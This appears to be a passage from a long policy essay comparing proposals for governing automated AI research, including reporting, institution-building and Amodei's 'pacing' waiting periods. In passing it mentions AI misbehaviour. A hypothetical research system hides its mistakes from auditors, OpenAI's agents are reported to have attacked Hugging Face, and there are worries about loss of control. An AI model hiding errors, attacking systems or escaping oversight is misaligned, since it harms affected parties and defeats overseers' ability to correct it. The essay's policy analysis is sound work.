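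Chan and colleagues call the dangers uncertain. AI might far surpass people at mathematics or hacking long before it did so at everything else, which would leave more time to respond. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the technologies it designed. AI could also speed up safety research. And capabilities might spread so quickly that nobody gets far ahead. That is only partly reassuring, because capabilities that spread fast enough to keep rival states evenly matched would also reach criminals.

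### What governments should prepare

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after smoke has come under the kitchen door. Some of the preparations Chan and colleagues want would have to run from the beginning, because they produce evidence about what is happening. Others would be used only if that evidence became alarming.

The first of Chan and colleagues' three priorities is visibility, or governments' ability to see how far companies have automated their research. Existing reporting rules either don't properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to measure. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report standard indicators to governments and independent auditors. These would include AI's share of research contributions, how fast algorithms are improving, how companies use AI in important research decisions, and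 any incidents involving internal systems.

Companies would also report how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems that do research. Economists need these figures to estimate whether automated research would speed up or slow down.

A government could go further and require an independent evaluation before a company uses a new system internally. It could also place auditors inside the company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The strictest requirements would apply only to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some threshold.

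Their second priority is to develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. A government might allow a company to continue development only if it monitors its automated research properly or consults outsiders. Some systems might have to run on networks disconnected from the internet. Officials would watch the data centres that run automated research and agree with their operators on how to pause a particular job. Engineers would need to develop ways to check compliance early, because a company or country is unlikely to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

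Chan and colleagues also propose the option of a speed limit on capabilities, which would be hard to write. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) had suggested a global limit that would keep technology and the economy from growing more than five times as fast as in 2023. Statisticians already measure economic output, but it might barely change during an explosion in AI capabilities that stayed inside a few laboratories. A limit on capabilities would avoid this problem but require an agreed measure of capability. Chan and colleagues admit it is unclear how such a measure should weigh a system that does old tasks more cheaply against one that does new tasks.

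Steering also includes encouraging useful work. Governments could offer prizes, tax incentives or grants of computing power for safety research or for developing treatments for neglected diseases. To reduce the risk of war, countries could share incident reports, rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games, and make clear whether and how they would deter one another from scaling up automated research.

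The third priority is adaptation. Chan and colleagues want emergency plans for sudden unemployment, international crises and loss of control over AI, as well as funding for medical defences against engineered diseases. They also want governments to respond faster, partly by using AI in their own work. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. More AI in government could be dangerous, so Chan and colleagues would add safeguards. A government could be required to use AI systems that follow the law and to publish key information about them. Citizens and civil society groups would get AI tools to detect and contest abuses.

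Other groups have reached similar conclusions. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes 23 "low-regret" recommendations, meaning they are worth adopting whether AI advances slowly or fast. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a RAND strategy in which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open and write "break-glass" plans for crises.

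The least developed part is how to decide when to activate a measure. In January 2026, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether automating AI research would make progress accelerate or level off. The experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle their disagreement. An intelligence explosion may also be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

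MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing early on a trigger point, such as the automation of 50% of the work of machine-learning researchers. The trigger would have to be defined carefully. Anthropic's 26% figure, for example, depends on what the company counts as "high-level" supervision, and a company facing a 50% trigger would have a reason to count strictly so that its figure stayed low. Chan and colleagues list indicators but don't say what level of each should trigger which measure, and they leave a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work. Without an agreed trigger, a government could have every policy tool ready and still spend months arguing about whether to use them.

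### What both camps support

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with more of this programme than their reputation suggests. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and expect AI to radically transform the world within the next decade. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The paper grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where Carlini, Larsen, Kapoor and others looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

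Both camps support these policies:

- Fund alignment research, including ways to monitor a model's reasoning and inspect its inner workings.
- Treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and never rely on alignment as the only defence.
- Keep current AI systems from running critical systems on their own, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making.
- Require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures and to publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe.
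- Have independent auditors evaluate systems during training and at the end of it.
- Strengthen protection for whistleblowers, and give independent safety researchers a legal safe harbour.
- Build technical expertise in government, so that officials can follow what the industry is doing.
- Help useful AI products spread through the economy, which also lets defenders learn to use them.
- Look out for a secret intelligence explosion, and make sure that information about capabilities and safety incidents gets out of the companies quickly.

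The last item, watching for an explosion in AI capabilities, matters most here. Narayanan and Kapoor support this even though they don't expect an explosion, because rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and openness is useful even if one never comes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, "things would not be normal at all", and their own framework will have failed or stopped being useful. Both camps define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Such systems would learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans. In return, the *AI 2027* camp accepts that AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI is close.

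Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a fast takeoff will happen. They think nobody can build strong AGI just by scaling up models in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the pace. Their framework might still be helpful if strong AGI arrived gradually. They also did not endorse speed limits or powers to pause research. But they would give up their framework in a fast takeoff, so they can't use it to show that ordinary policy would be enough for one.

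Both camps therefore think these measures are worth having, but they disagree about whether the measures would be enough. They disagree most clearly about control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect methods other than alignment to help keep AI systems manageable. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems, but predicts that those methods will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

An auditor might discover that a company's research system has been hiding its mistakes. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the company can restrict the system's access, monitor it more closely and carry on. But nobody may know how to fix or contain the problem if *AI 2027* is right about very advanced systems. The audit would be valuable in both cases, but in the second the government would also need a way to stop the work.

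### Whether this justifies any precaution

Critics can object that this reasoning would justify almost anything. If an intelligence explosion could be catastrophic, might begin soon, and would leave no time to respond, then any restriction looks minor by comparison. Officials could have used the same reasoning to keep encryption from the public in the 1990s.

Chan and colleagues qualify their own case by telling policymakers to weigh the danger of an unchecked intelligence explosion against the abuse of new powers and the delay of progress. They warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down research at every company except one that it favoured. This would help create the concentration of power that they fear. Anyone who proposes a power to pause research therefore has to explain who could use it, on what evidence, and who could overrule them.

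Delay can also cause deaths. An intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, so if a pause holds back a system that would have been safe, some patients would die waiting for cures it would have helped find. A supporter of the pause has to count those deaths along with the ones the pause might prevent.

The proposals differ greatly in the burdens and risks they create. An emergency plan or a war game restricts nobody. Reporting takes up staff time and creates some risk that commercial secrets will leak. A power to pause research does little harm while nobody uses it, but an unscrupulous government might misuse it. A tight speed limit introduced today would impose its full burden immediately, before anyone knew whether it was necessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that much preparation wastes little if it turns out to be unneeded. That is a strong argument for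 the plans and war games, but it gives almost no support to an immediate speed limit.

Preparing early could also make a later restriction less extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's own definition. Suppose Congress debates and passes a law that lets officials pause research, within set limits and based on published indicators. An official who used that power two years later would be following the law and acting on evidence already available, and the president would not need to improvise an executive order. People who distrust emergency powers therefore have a good reason to want the law written in advance, though they also have reason to worry that a later government could stretch the power to cover something else. Preventing that would require regulators who understand the evidence, and courts and legislators who can block such uses.

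## The case for strengthening institutions first

A law that lets officials pause AI research will work only if those officials can understand the evidence, act in time and stay within the law's limits. Some writers therefore want to strengthen institutions first. They think nobody can yet write good rules for superintelligence, and that the best preparation is to make governments able to decide well when they have to.

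### Why rules written today would mostly miss

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this case in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* in March 2025. He expects AI to arrive in two stages. The first is AGI, which he defines as systems that can do human-level economic work at scale. The second is systems with superhuman planning, research and invention. He thinks the gap between them will probably last years, because businesses adopt AI slowly, researchers still need breakthroughs, and data centres take time to build.

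A capable state could use that gap to intervene. Advanced AI needs so much computing power and electricity that a developer would find it hard to hide. The government could therefore set conditions on how a company builds a superintelligent system, take over the project, share it with other countries or forbid it. Each choice could go badly. For example, a hasty nationalisation might leave a few people with lasting power.

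Leicht disagrees with the many people who think they should draft policies for superintelligence now. Nobody knows much about how such systems will work, what dangers they will bring or what governments will be able to do by then. He says that earlier proposals of this kind attracted a lot of attention but turned out mostly inapplicable. Proposals on the necessary scale are also unlikely to pass until voters and legislators have seen human-level AI at work. By then, researchers should also have a better idea of what comes next. He therefore expects the decisive choices to come after AGI is in wide use.

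AGI could also badly damage the political systems that have to make those choices. An AI agent that can replace a remote office worker would threaten jobs in every region, including those of young and well-off people with political influence. Governments might respond by cracking down on the technology or by offering benefits they cannot afford for long. Countries without access to the best systems could fall behind, and a country that expected a rival to pull ahead might attack while it still could. Leicht thinks this fear helped cause the wars of 1904 and 1914.

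Legislators might also fail to understand what was happening. Leicht recalls hearings in which some members of Congress could not follow how social media companies make money. A frightening incident might get their attention, but he expects so many alarms at once that officials would struggle to tell which mattered.

### Jobs and access as preparation

Leicht therefore recommends that governments soften job losses, keep frontier AI available to many countries and build up their own expertise. People worried about superintelligence often dismiss this kind of work as too small.

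Wide access to frontier AI would give fewer governments a reason to feel cornered. Open markets, international agreements or competitive open-source products could provide that access. In May 2026, Leicht predicted in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that access would soon be "scarce and selective". In an interview with Tom Reed, he asked what a country could do with a lead of two to six months "on all the secrets of the world".

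This advice conflicts with the effort to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals for as long as possible. An open-source model that reassures a middle-sized country is also available to anyone who wants to attack its hospitals. A company could instead sell access through its own servers and cut off customers who misuse it, but a country has little reason to feel secure if an American company can cut it off.

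Leicht wants political parties and trade unions to discuss workable responses to AI's effects on jobs before the subject becomes a partisan fight. He has since developed some responses with Dean Ball, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation who was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In *Betting on Humans*, Leicht and Ball (2026) admit that nobody knows which jobs will go, or when. They want official statisticians to get faster data, including figures on AI use that only the AI companies hold. They don't trust those companies to be the only source on job losses, because so much of the companies' future revenue depends on selling to white-collar employers.

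They also propose a temporary subsidy for junior workers, so that firms keep looking for ways to use them. In the simplest version, an employer could deduct half of a new worker's wage from its taxable income, and the share would fall by ten percentage points a year. American employers already deduct wages as a business expense, so the subsidy would have to be an extra deduction or a credit. With an extra deduction, a company paying the 21% federal rate would save $6,300 in the first year on a $60,000 salary. That may be too little to preserve a job that an AI agent can do for much less.

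*Betting on Humans* also warns those who want to put institutions first that voters who fear for their jobs will not settle for slightly more capable agencies. Leicht and Ball think that if thoughtful politicians offer nothing else, these voters will turn to populists who at least seem to take the problem seriously.

### Radical optionality

Leicht (2025) says little about how a state should acquire expertise. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, who have also written on AI regulation for the Institute for Law & AI, give a much fuller plan in *Radical Optionality*, an essay published on 20 April 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic soon endorsed it in *Import AI 456* (2026), where he agreed with every recommendation and said he had argued for many of them himself.

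By optionality, Winter and Bullock mean keeping as many choices open as possible. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the ability to regulate well later. The argument depends on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. By this they mean AI that brings a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
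2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

The fourth assumption makes the plan urgent. If a government could hire the right experts and set up secure testing in a month, it could safely wait. In a web version of the essay, Winter and Bullock also assume that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The argument doesn't need this assumption, because someone who expects AI to do more harm than good has at least as much reason to want competent regulators.

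The plan is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should put almost unlimited money, effort and political capital into it. In their view, the stakes justify even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. This argument is more persuasive for money than for effort or political capital. A rich country can borrow more money, but it has a limited supply of experts on frontier AI, and a legislature that will pass only one AI bill in a session has to choose which one.

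Most of the measures are modest. Companies would publish safety information that is not commercially sensitive and send the rest to a federal office. The Biden administration proposed a similar reporting rule, which Winter and Bullock say would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock would also protect employees who report a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law, and would later add independent audits.

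Supporters of strengthening institutions first also want rules that officials can update. In 2024, California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Had the bill become law, legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, whereas an agency could have revised its own definition much faster. Winter and Bullock also suggest that regulators use "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated condition is met.

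Winter and Bullock want governments to hire more experts than they currently need, so that some are in reserve for an emergency. Private pay can be many times a government salary, so they also suggest a "reserve corps" of people from industry whom officials could call on for advice. Many of the best-informed members would presumably work for the companies they were advising on, so the government would need some independent experts of its own to judge their advice. Winter and Bullock also want better protection against theft of model weights, because a government cannot control how people use a system if a foreign state already has a copy.

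Much of this requires action by Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023. Winter and Bullock cite that figure to explain why Congress should not block state AI laws before it has written a federal replacement. By contrast, the White House's March 2026 policy framework concentrated on overriding state rules, according to *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations. The slowness of Congress is also a problem for Winter and Bullock's own plan, since Congress would have to approve the authorities and budgets they want.

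### Checking the companies' promises

Ball expects AI research to be automated quickly but still opposes mandatory safety standards for now. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Ball (2026) predicted in February that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that nearly all of it would be AI. Much of the public might not notice, just as a bystander may not see the difference between a car passing at 200 miles an hour and one passing at 300.

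In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball (2026) doubts that officials could write standards better than the laboratories' current practice, and thinks their standards would probably make safety worse. He also worries about rules that outlast their usefulness. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that his big concern was locking society into a bad arrangement.

But he does not want governments to take the companies' word for everything. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Neither law provides for anyone to check in advance that a company is following its own plan. In February 2026, within a day of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, an AI safety group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking the California law. No trusted body existed to settle the dispute, so people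 argued about it online.

Ball wants to model AI oversight on financial auditing. Private firms check Walmart's accounts against standards that a private non-profit writes, under the supervision of a federal regulator. The fees average less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue. Ball wants similar private bodies, overseen by federal agencies, to verify that AI laboratories keep their safety promises and to advise the government on what automated research means for jobs and national security. The system could start without a new law if insurers agreed to cover only laboratories that passed these checks. Ball discloses that he advises two organisations in this field and owns a small stake in one of them, an AI insurance start-up.

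An auditor can check a company's accounts against its bank statements, but an AI verifier would check whether a company had followed a policy it wrote itself, so a company with a weak policy could pass easily. Ball lists other ways the system could fail, including industry influence over the verifiers and box-ticking. Someone competent would have to watch for these problems, and Winter and Bullock point out that private governance always depends in the end on a capable government office. Ball's plan therefore needs a smaller version of Winter and Bullock's. He expected independent verification to become practical "over the coming year or two", the same period in which he expected the laboratories to reach workforces of hundreds of thousands.

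### How prepared is Europe?

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025), a detailed audit of the European Union written for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, suggests how far a large government can be from any of this. Negele, Juijn and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and they think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They assessed Europe on three dimensions.

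| Dimension | What it covers | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic awareness | Whether governments can follow frontier AI and understand what it means for them | The EU AI Office started with €46 million, less than half the initial budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Germany has no equivalent institute. |
| Competitive position and leverage | Whether Europe has the models, chips, money and bargaining power to influence others | European models trail the leaders by 6 to 12 months. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing power and attracts about 6% of AI venture capital. |
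| Robustness of strategy | Whether plans are clear, funded, coordinated and easy to change | Several departments and 27 countries share the work. Of a planned €200 billion in AI investment, only about €7 billion is new public money. |

The EU AI Office and its British counterpart have opposite strengths. The EU office has legal powers to demand information from frontier companies, but rigid pay scales and slow hiring make it hard to recruit engineers who could interpret that information. The British institute is exempt from many civil service rules on pay and recruitment and assembled a team of leading researchers within three months, but it relies much more on companies' cooperation. Negele and colleagues think Europe could improve its awareness fairly easily, since the experts exist and Europe mostly lacks the political will.

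Bargaining power is harder to acquire. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives Europe something that both America and China need. But ASML depends on American technology, and China could retaliate against tighter export controls. Europe's decisions on tax, the budget and foreign policy also need unanimity, so one country can hold up the rest, as Hungary did when it vetoed an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine.

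Negele and colleagues recommend that the President of the European Commission order an "AGI Preparedness Report". A lead author with technical credibility and the highest political standing would write it with a small expert team, ideally within six months. They chose a report over immediate action because Europe may get only a few attempts, and hundreds of billions of euros spent on the wrong data centres would be hard to recover.

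Their model is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. A year after it appeared, the EU had fully implemented 43 of its 383 recommendations. If AGI is ten years away, Europe has time for a careful study followed by slow progress, but in a takeoff lasting a year, half the time would be gone before the study was finished. The think tank CFG has since moved on to specific measures. Its *AI Preparedness* sets out twenty policy options that its staff tested against five scenarios for AI.

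The closest American counterpart, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, puts more weight on acting quickly. The November 2025 report, by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, recommends that federal agencies write contingency plans and rehearse incidents with AI companies. It also recommends drafting a plan for mandatory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail.

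### Capable governments can also do harm

An agency that is good at regulating AI could regulate too much, or serve leaders who want to punish their opponents. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures are hard to abuse. A whistleblower law or a testing laboratory gives officials information without much power over anyone. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because those would be easier to abuse.

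They illustrate the danger with the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. They write that the government appears to have used powers meant for use against foreign adversaries and in wartime to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. But they admit that in a real emergency, people might want the government to exclude a company from military supply chains or force it to change a model.

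Officials in that case used powers they already had, so keeping the government ignorant about AI would not have protected Anthropic. But the case also shows a weakness in Winter and Bullock's safeguards, which rely on Congress and the White House to oversee the agencies. White House oversight is little help when the executive branch is abusing its power. A confidential file on every company's security failures could also be dangerous, because it would be as useful to a president looking for a reason to go after one of those companies as to an honest regulator.

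Winter and Bullock suggest letting officials use only "law-following" AI systems that have passed tests of whether they refuse illegal orders. This could partly replace the protection that human soldiers and civil servants provide when they refuse such orders. The protection would depend on who designed the tests and whether courts could enforce the rule against the government.

Leaving out emergency powers is also risky. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that if people lost control of an advanced system, the executive would have to act quickly and decisively. Under their plan, officials might understand what was going wrong but have no legal power to stop it. If-then rules could fill some of that gap, provided regulators had the legal authority to write them and had done so beforehand.

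### Whether there will be a middle period

Leicht says his argument fits many views about how fast AI will progress, but not the view that a rapid intelligence explosion is coming. His argument requires a period in which AGI is widely used but superintelligence does not yet exist. If a company achieved human-level AI research one January, kept the system for its own use, and had a superintelligent one by the next January, most offices would look much as before. Mass unemployment would not have damaged politics, but AI would also not have drawn the public attention that Leicht thinks serious policy requires. The government would have to make its decisions with the laws and staff it had at the start.

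In April 2025, Leicht argued in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that very fast progress tends to slow itself down, because it strains organisations, forces hard choices about computing power and provokes a backlash. The limit on computing power applies even to secret research, since chips running experiments cannot also serve paying customers, but a backlash depends on people knowing what is going on. Toby Ord's finding that runaway growth is hard to achieve also supports Leicht's argument a little, though growth well short of that can still compress the middle period into a year.

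Experts disagree about how likely a dramatic acceleration is, but CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that the possibility warrants preparation now. In a comment on Ball's essay, a member of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that AI was speeding up research by less than 50% in February 2026. The group expects a sudden jump around the point of full automation. If that is right, the time to build institutions is before the jump, while the effects still look manageable.

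Some of the institution-building would be useful either way. Secure model weights, tested emergency plans and inspectors who understand AI research would all help in a one-year explosion, though a five-year subsidy for junior workers would not. But even the useful measures take time, and Winter and Bullock themselves say building the necessary capacity takes years. Their plan is a good reason to start immediately, but a government that follows it may still not be ready for an explosion that begins next year.

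Politics may limit the time for strengthening institutions more than the technology does. In a 2026 conversation for ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht discussed why even a little AI-caused unemployment could upend national politics, especially if agents replace junior office workers. The turmoil he once expected after AGI might therefore start before it. *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) predicts a brief opening for American policy right after the November 2026 midterm elections, followed by chaos once the primaries begin.

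In Leicht's account, technology and economics will mostly determine how long the middle period lasts. Governments could also try to lengthen it by limiting how fast companies develop more capable systems while the new institutions are being built.

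## The case for slowing AI enough for policy to keep up

Most of the measures described so far would change the rules but let companies decide how fast AI improves. Pacing would deliberately limit how fast the most capable systems improve, without stopping development, so that safety research and lawmaking get more time for each step. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Leicht, Winter and Bullock would make those institutions faster, and supporters of pacing would also slow AI development.

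Even a partial slowdown would help if legislatures never got faster. If a law takes eighteen months to pass, research at twice the present pace would produce three years' worth of progress in that time, compared with seven and a half years' worth at five times the present pace.

### The letter and the first essay

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is a more modest request than a slowdown, but the tools probably have to come first, because a company is unlikely to slow down by an agreed amount until somebody can measure how fast its rivals are going.

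*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) took up the letter's phrase that September and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a personal forecast. The incident did very little economic damage, and it is better evidence of what such agents might attempt than of what they could soon achieve.

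Amodei thinks the calls for a pause that began in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent it on alignment.

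Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators in every frontier company, having companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Parekh (2026) reported in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly supported Amodei by that evening. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips these companies use, had already dissented.

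### Five principles for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law based on five principles. The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

The first principle is risk assessment. A company would have to assess a frontier model each time it began training one or using one internally, as well as before release. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that keeping a model inside the company does not make theft or misbehaviour any less likely. Companies would also disclose serious incidents and give the sensitive details to regulators or independent evaluators. This would fill much of the gap that Chan and colleagues found in existing reporting rules.

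Next, government agencies, or private testers they license, would test and audit models for biological, cyber and national security dangers and for loss of control. The government could then block a release or an internal training run. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret. He has some reason to worry, since according to Parekh the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June.

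Tests at fixed moments miss what happens between them, so under the third principle, evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the main passage. Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to help with mundane work such as filtering data. At the other, an AI system would build its successor without any human intervention or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow. To draw a line between these extremes, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps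 60 to 90 days during which nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

The fifth principle is to pace frontier AI development as a whole. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes two methods that Amodei considered. The government could limit the computing power used for AI research, or it could forbid companies to train or deploy more capable models until they had developed safeguards to match. Amodei prefers the second method because it rewards companies for making their models safer. He suggested that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when to hold a model back.

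A waiting period would last the same number of days no matter how safe the model was. Under the fifth principle, a well-protected model might go ahead at once while a dangerous one stayed blocked for years. The fifth principle is therefore more powerful, but it depends much more on officials' judgement, because they would have to decide which safeguards were good enough.

Parekh argues that the blocking powers are close to a licence to train, which the government could refuse even without an imminent danger. Kapoor and Narayanan place such licensing high on their spectrum of extraordinary measures. The law would lack two of their three marks of an extraordinary measure, because Congress would pass it in the usual way and it would restrict the companies whose systems pose the danger. But it would be far stronger than any AI law Congress has passed, and Congress would have to pass it quickly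 before pacing could give legislators more time.

### How a waiting period would slow the loop

A waiting period would interrupt the research loop just before a new model was used to help develop its successor. The company could still sell the new model and study its safety, but its researchers would have to keep using the previous model for development.

Suppose it takes *B* days to build a model with its predecessor's help, followed by a wait of *W* days. Each generation then takes *B* + *W* days, so there are 365 / (*B* + *W*) generations per year. However fast the research becomes, this number cannot exceed 365 / *W*. The table shows generations per year.

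| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Almost none | No limit | 26.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

A 60-day wait slows development by about a quarter when a model takes six months to build, and by about nine tenths when it takes a week. It therefore restrains companies most when development is very fast, which is the situation people fear most, and fairly little before then. The length of the wait also matters a great deal, because it limits how many generations of models can be built in a year. If each generation doubled the productivity of AI research, four generations in a year would multiply it by 16 and six by 64. A 14-day wait would allow 26 generations, which would multiply it by about 67 million.

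Ord's mathematics supports the idea of a fixed wait between AI generations, because runaway growth requires the time between generations to keep shrinking, and the wait would set a minimum. But companies would then have a reason to make each generation a larger jump. Larger jumps are harder to test, so regulators would also need the power to block a model.

The calculation assumes that companies obey the rule and that no useful work happens during the wait. In practice, companies could get round the rule in several ways. For example, because it would apply to a model with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company might train ten models, each 5% better than the last. The tenth would be 63% better than the starting point, although no single step looked significant. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had gone through a wait, but they would need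 a reliable measure of capability, which Chan and colleagues admit is hard to define.

Older models would also remain available, so a company could start building the next model during the wait by running many more copies of the previous one or giving it better tools. The company might also use the new model for work that officially had some other purpose. For example, a model that finds security flaws in training software will probably also find faults that slow training. An embedded evaluator could look at what the new model was doing each day, but would often have to decide what counts as capabilities research.

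### China

The rule's largest gap is that it would not bind developers in other countries. In *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Parekh (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If a Chinese company never waited but otherwise worked at the same speed, the Americans would lose 60 to 90 days of their lead with each generation. A six-month lead would be gone after two or three generations, and a twelve-month lead after four to six.

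Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's reply to this concern: the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on export controls. He also welcomes the hotline that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up for reporting AI incidents.

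Export controls could make the calculation above too pessimistic, because automated research needs a lot of computing power. A Chinese company with too few chips could not run its own research loop at full speed, so the American lead might last through many more waiting periods. But the controls would have to work well for years. If they did not, the American government would probably face strong pressure to drop the waiting period as soon as a Chinese model caught up, which could be just when the research loop was becoming dangerous. Pacing by one country therefore looks practical for about a year, but much less so for a decade.

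### What Anthropic has done already

Anthropic has started to follow some of these principles without a law. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists the main steps. The company will now wait 14 days before letting any new model that advances the frontier help develop more capable successors. It has postponed pre-training, the first main stage of training, for its next generation of models from November until at least January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following.

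Three outside organisations, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, now have evaluators inside Anthropic. Johnson adds that the company delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved monitoring. Amodei says that no safety incident led to the training delay, and that the company will extend it if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January.

Anthropic gives something up by taking these steps, but the waiting period is much weaker than the one Amodei wants Congress to impose. It lasts 14 days rather than 60 or 90. Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier, and it can end the experiment at any time. Safety and security teams can use a new model immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the difference to commercial pressure. Amodei says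 the wait may grow longer, and that American companies are so closely matched that even six weeks is a substantial delay.

Häggström, a longstanding critic of the race to build superintelligence, calculates how much time Anthropic's 14-day wait would add. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's power to stop it, and that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days. Under the same assumptions, the proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, or roughly twelve to eighteen months. Amodei said he wanted an extra year or two. Anthropic's wait would fall far short of that, but the law might achieve it if companies found few ways round it.

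Anthropic has also been speeding up. The Straits Times reports that METR found the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At double the speed, a year's work at the old pace would take six months, or about seven and a half with the six-week delay. Even after slowing down, Anthropic would be well ahead of its earlier pace.

### A pause agreed in advance

A waiting period would apply to every sufficiently advanced model, whether or not anyone thought an intelligence explosion had begun. William MacAskill of Forethought has sketched an alternative in which the United States would commit in advance to a single one-month pause. This is a trigger rule, a measure agreed beforehand that takes effect when a stated indicator is reached.

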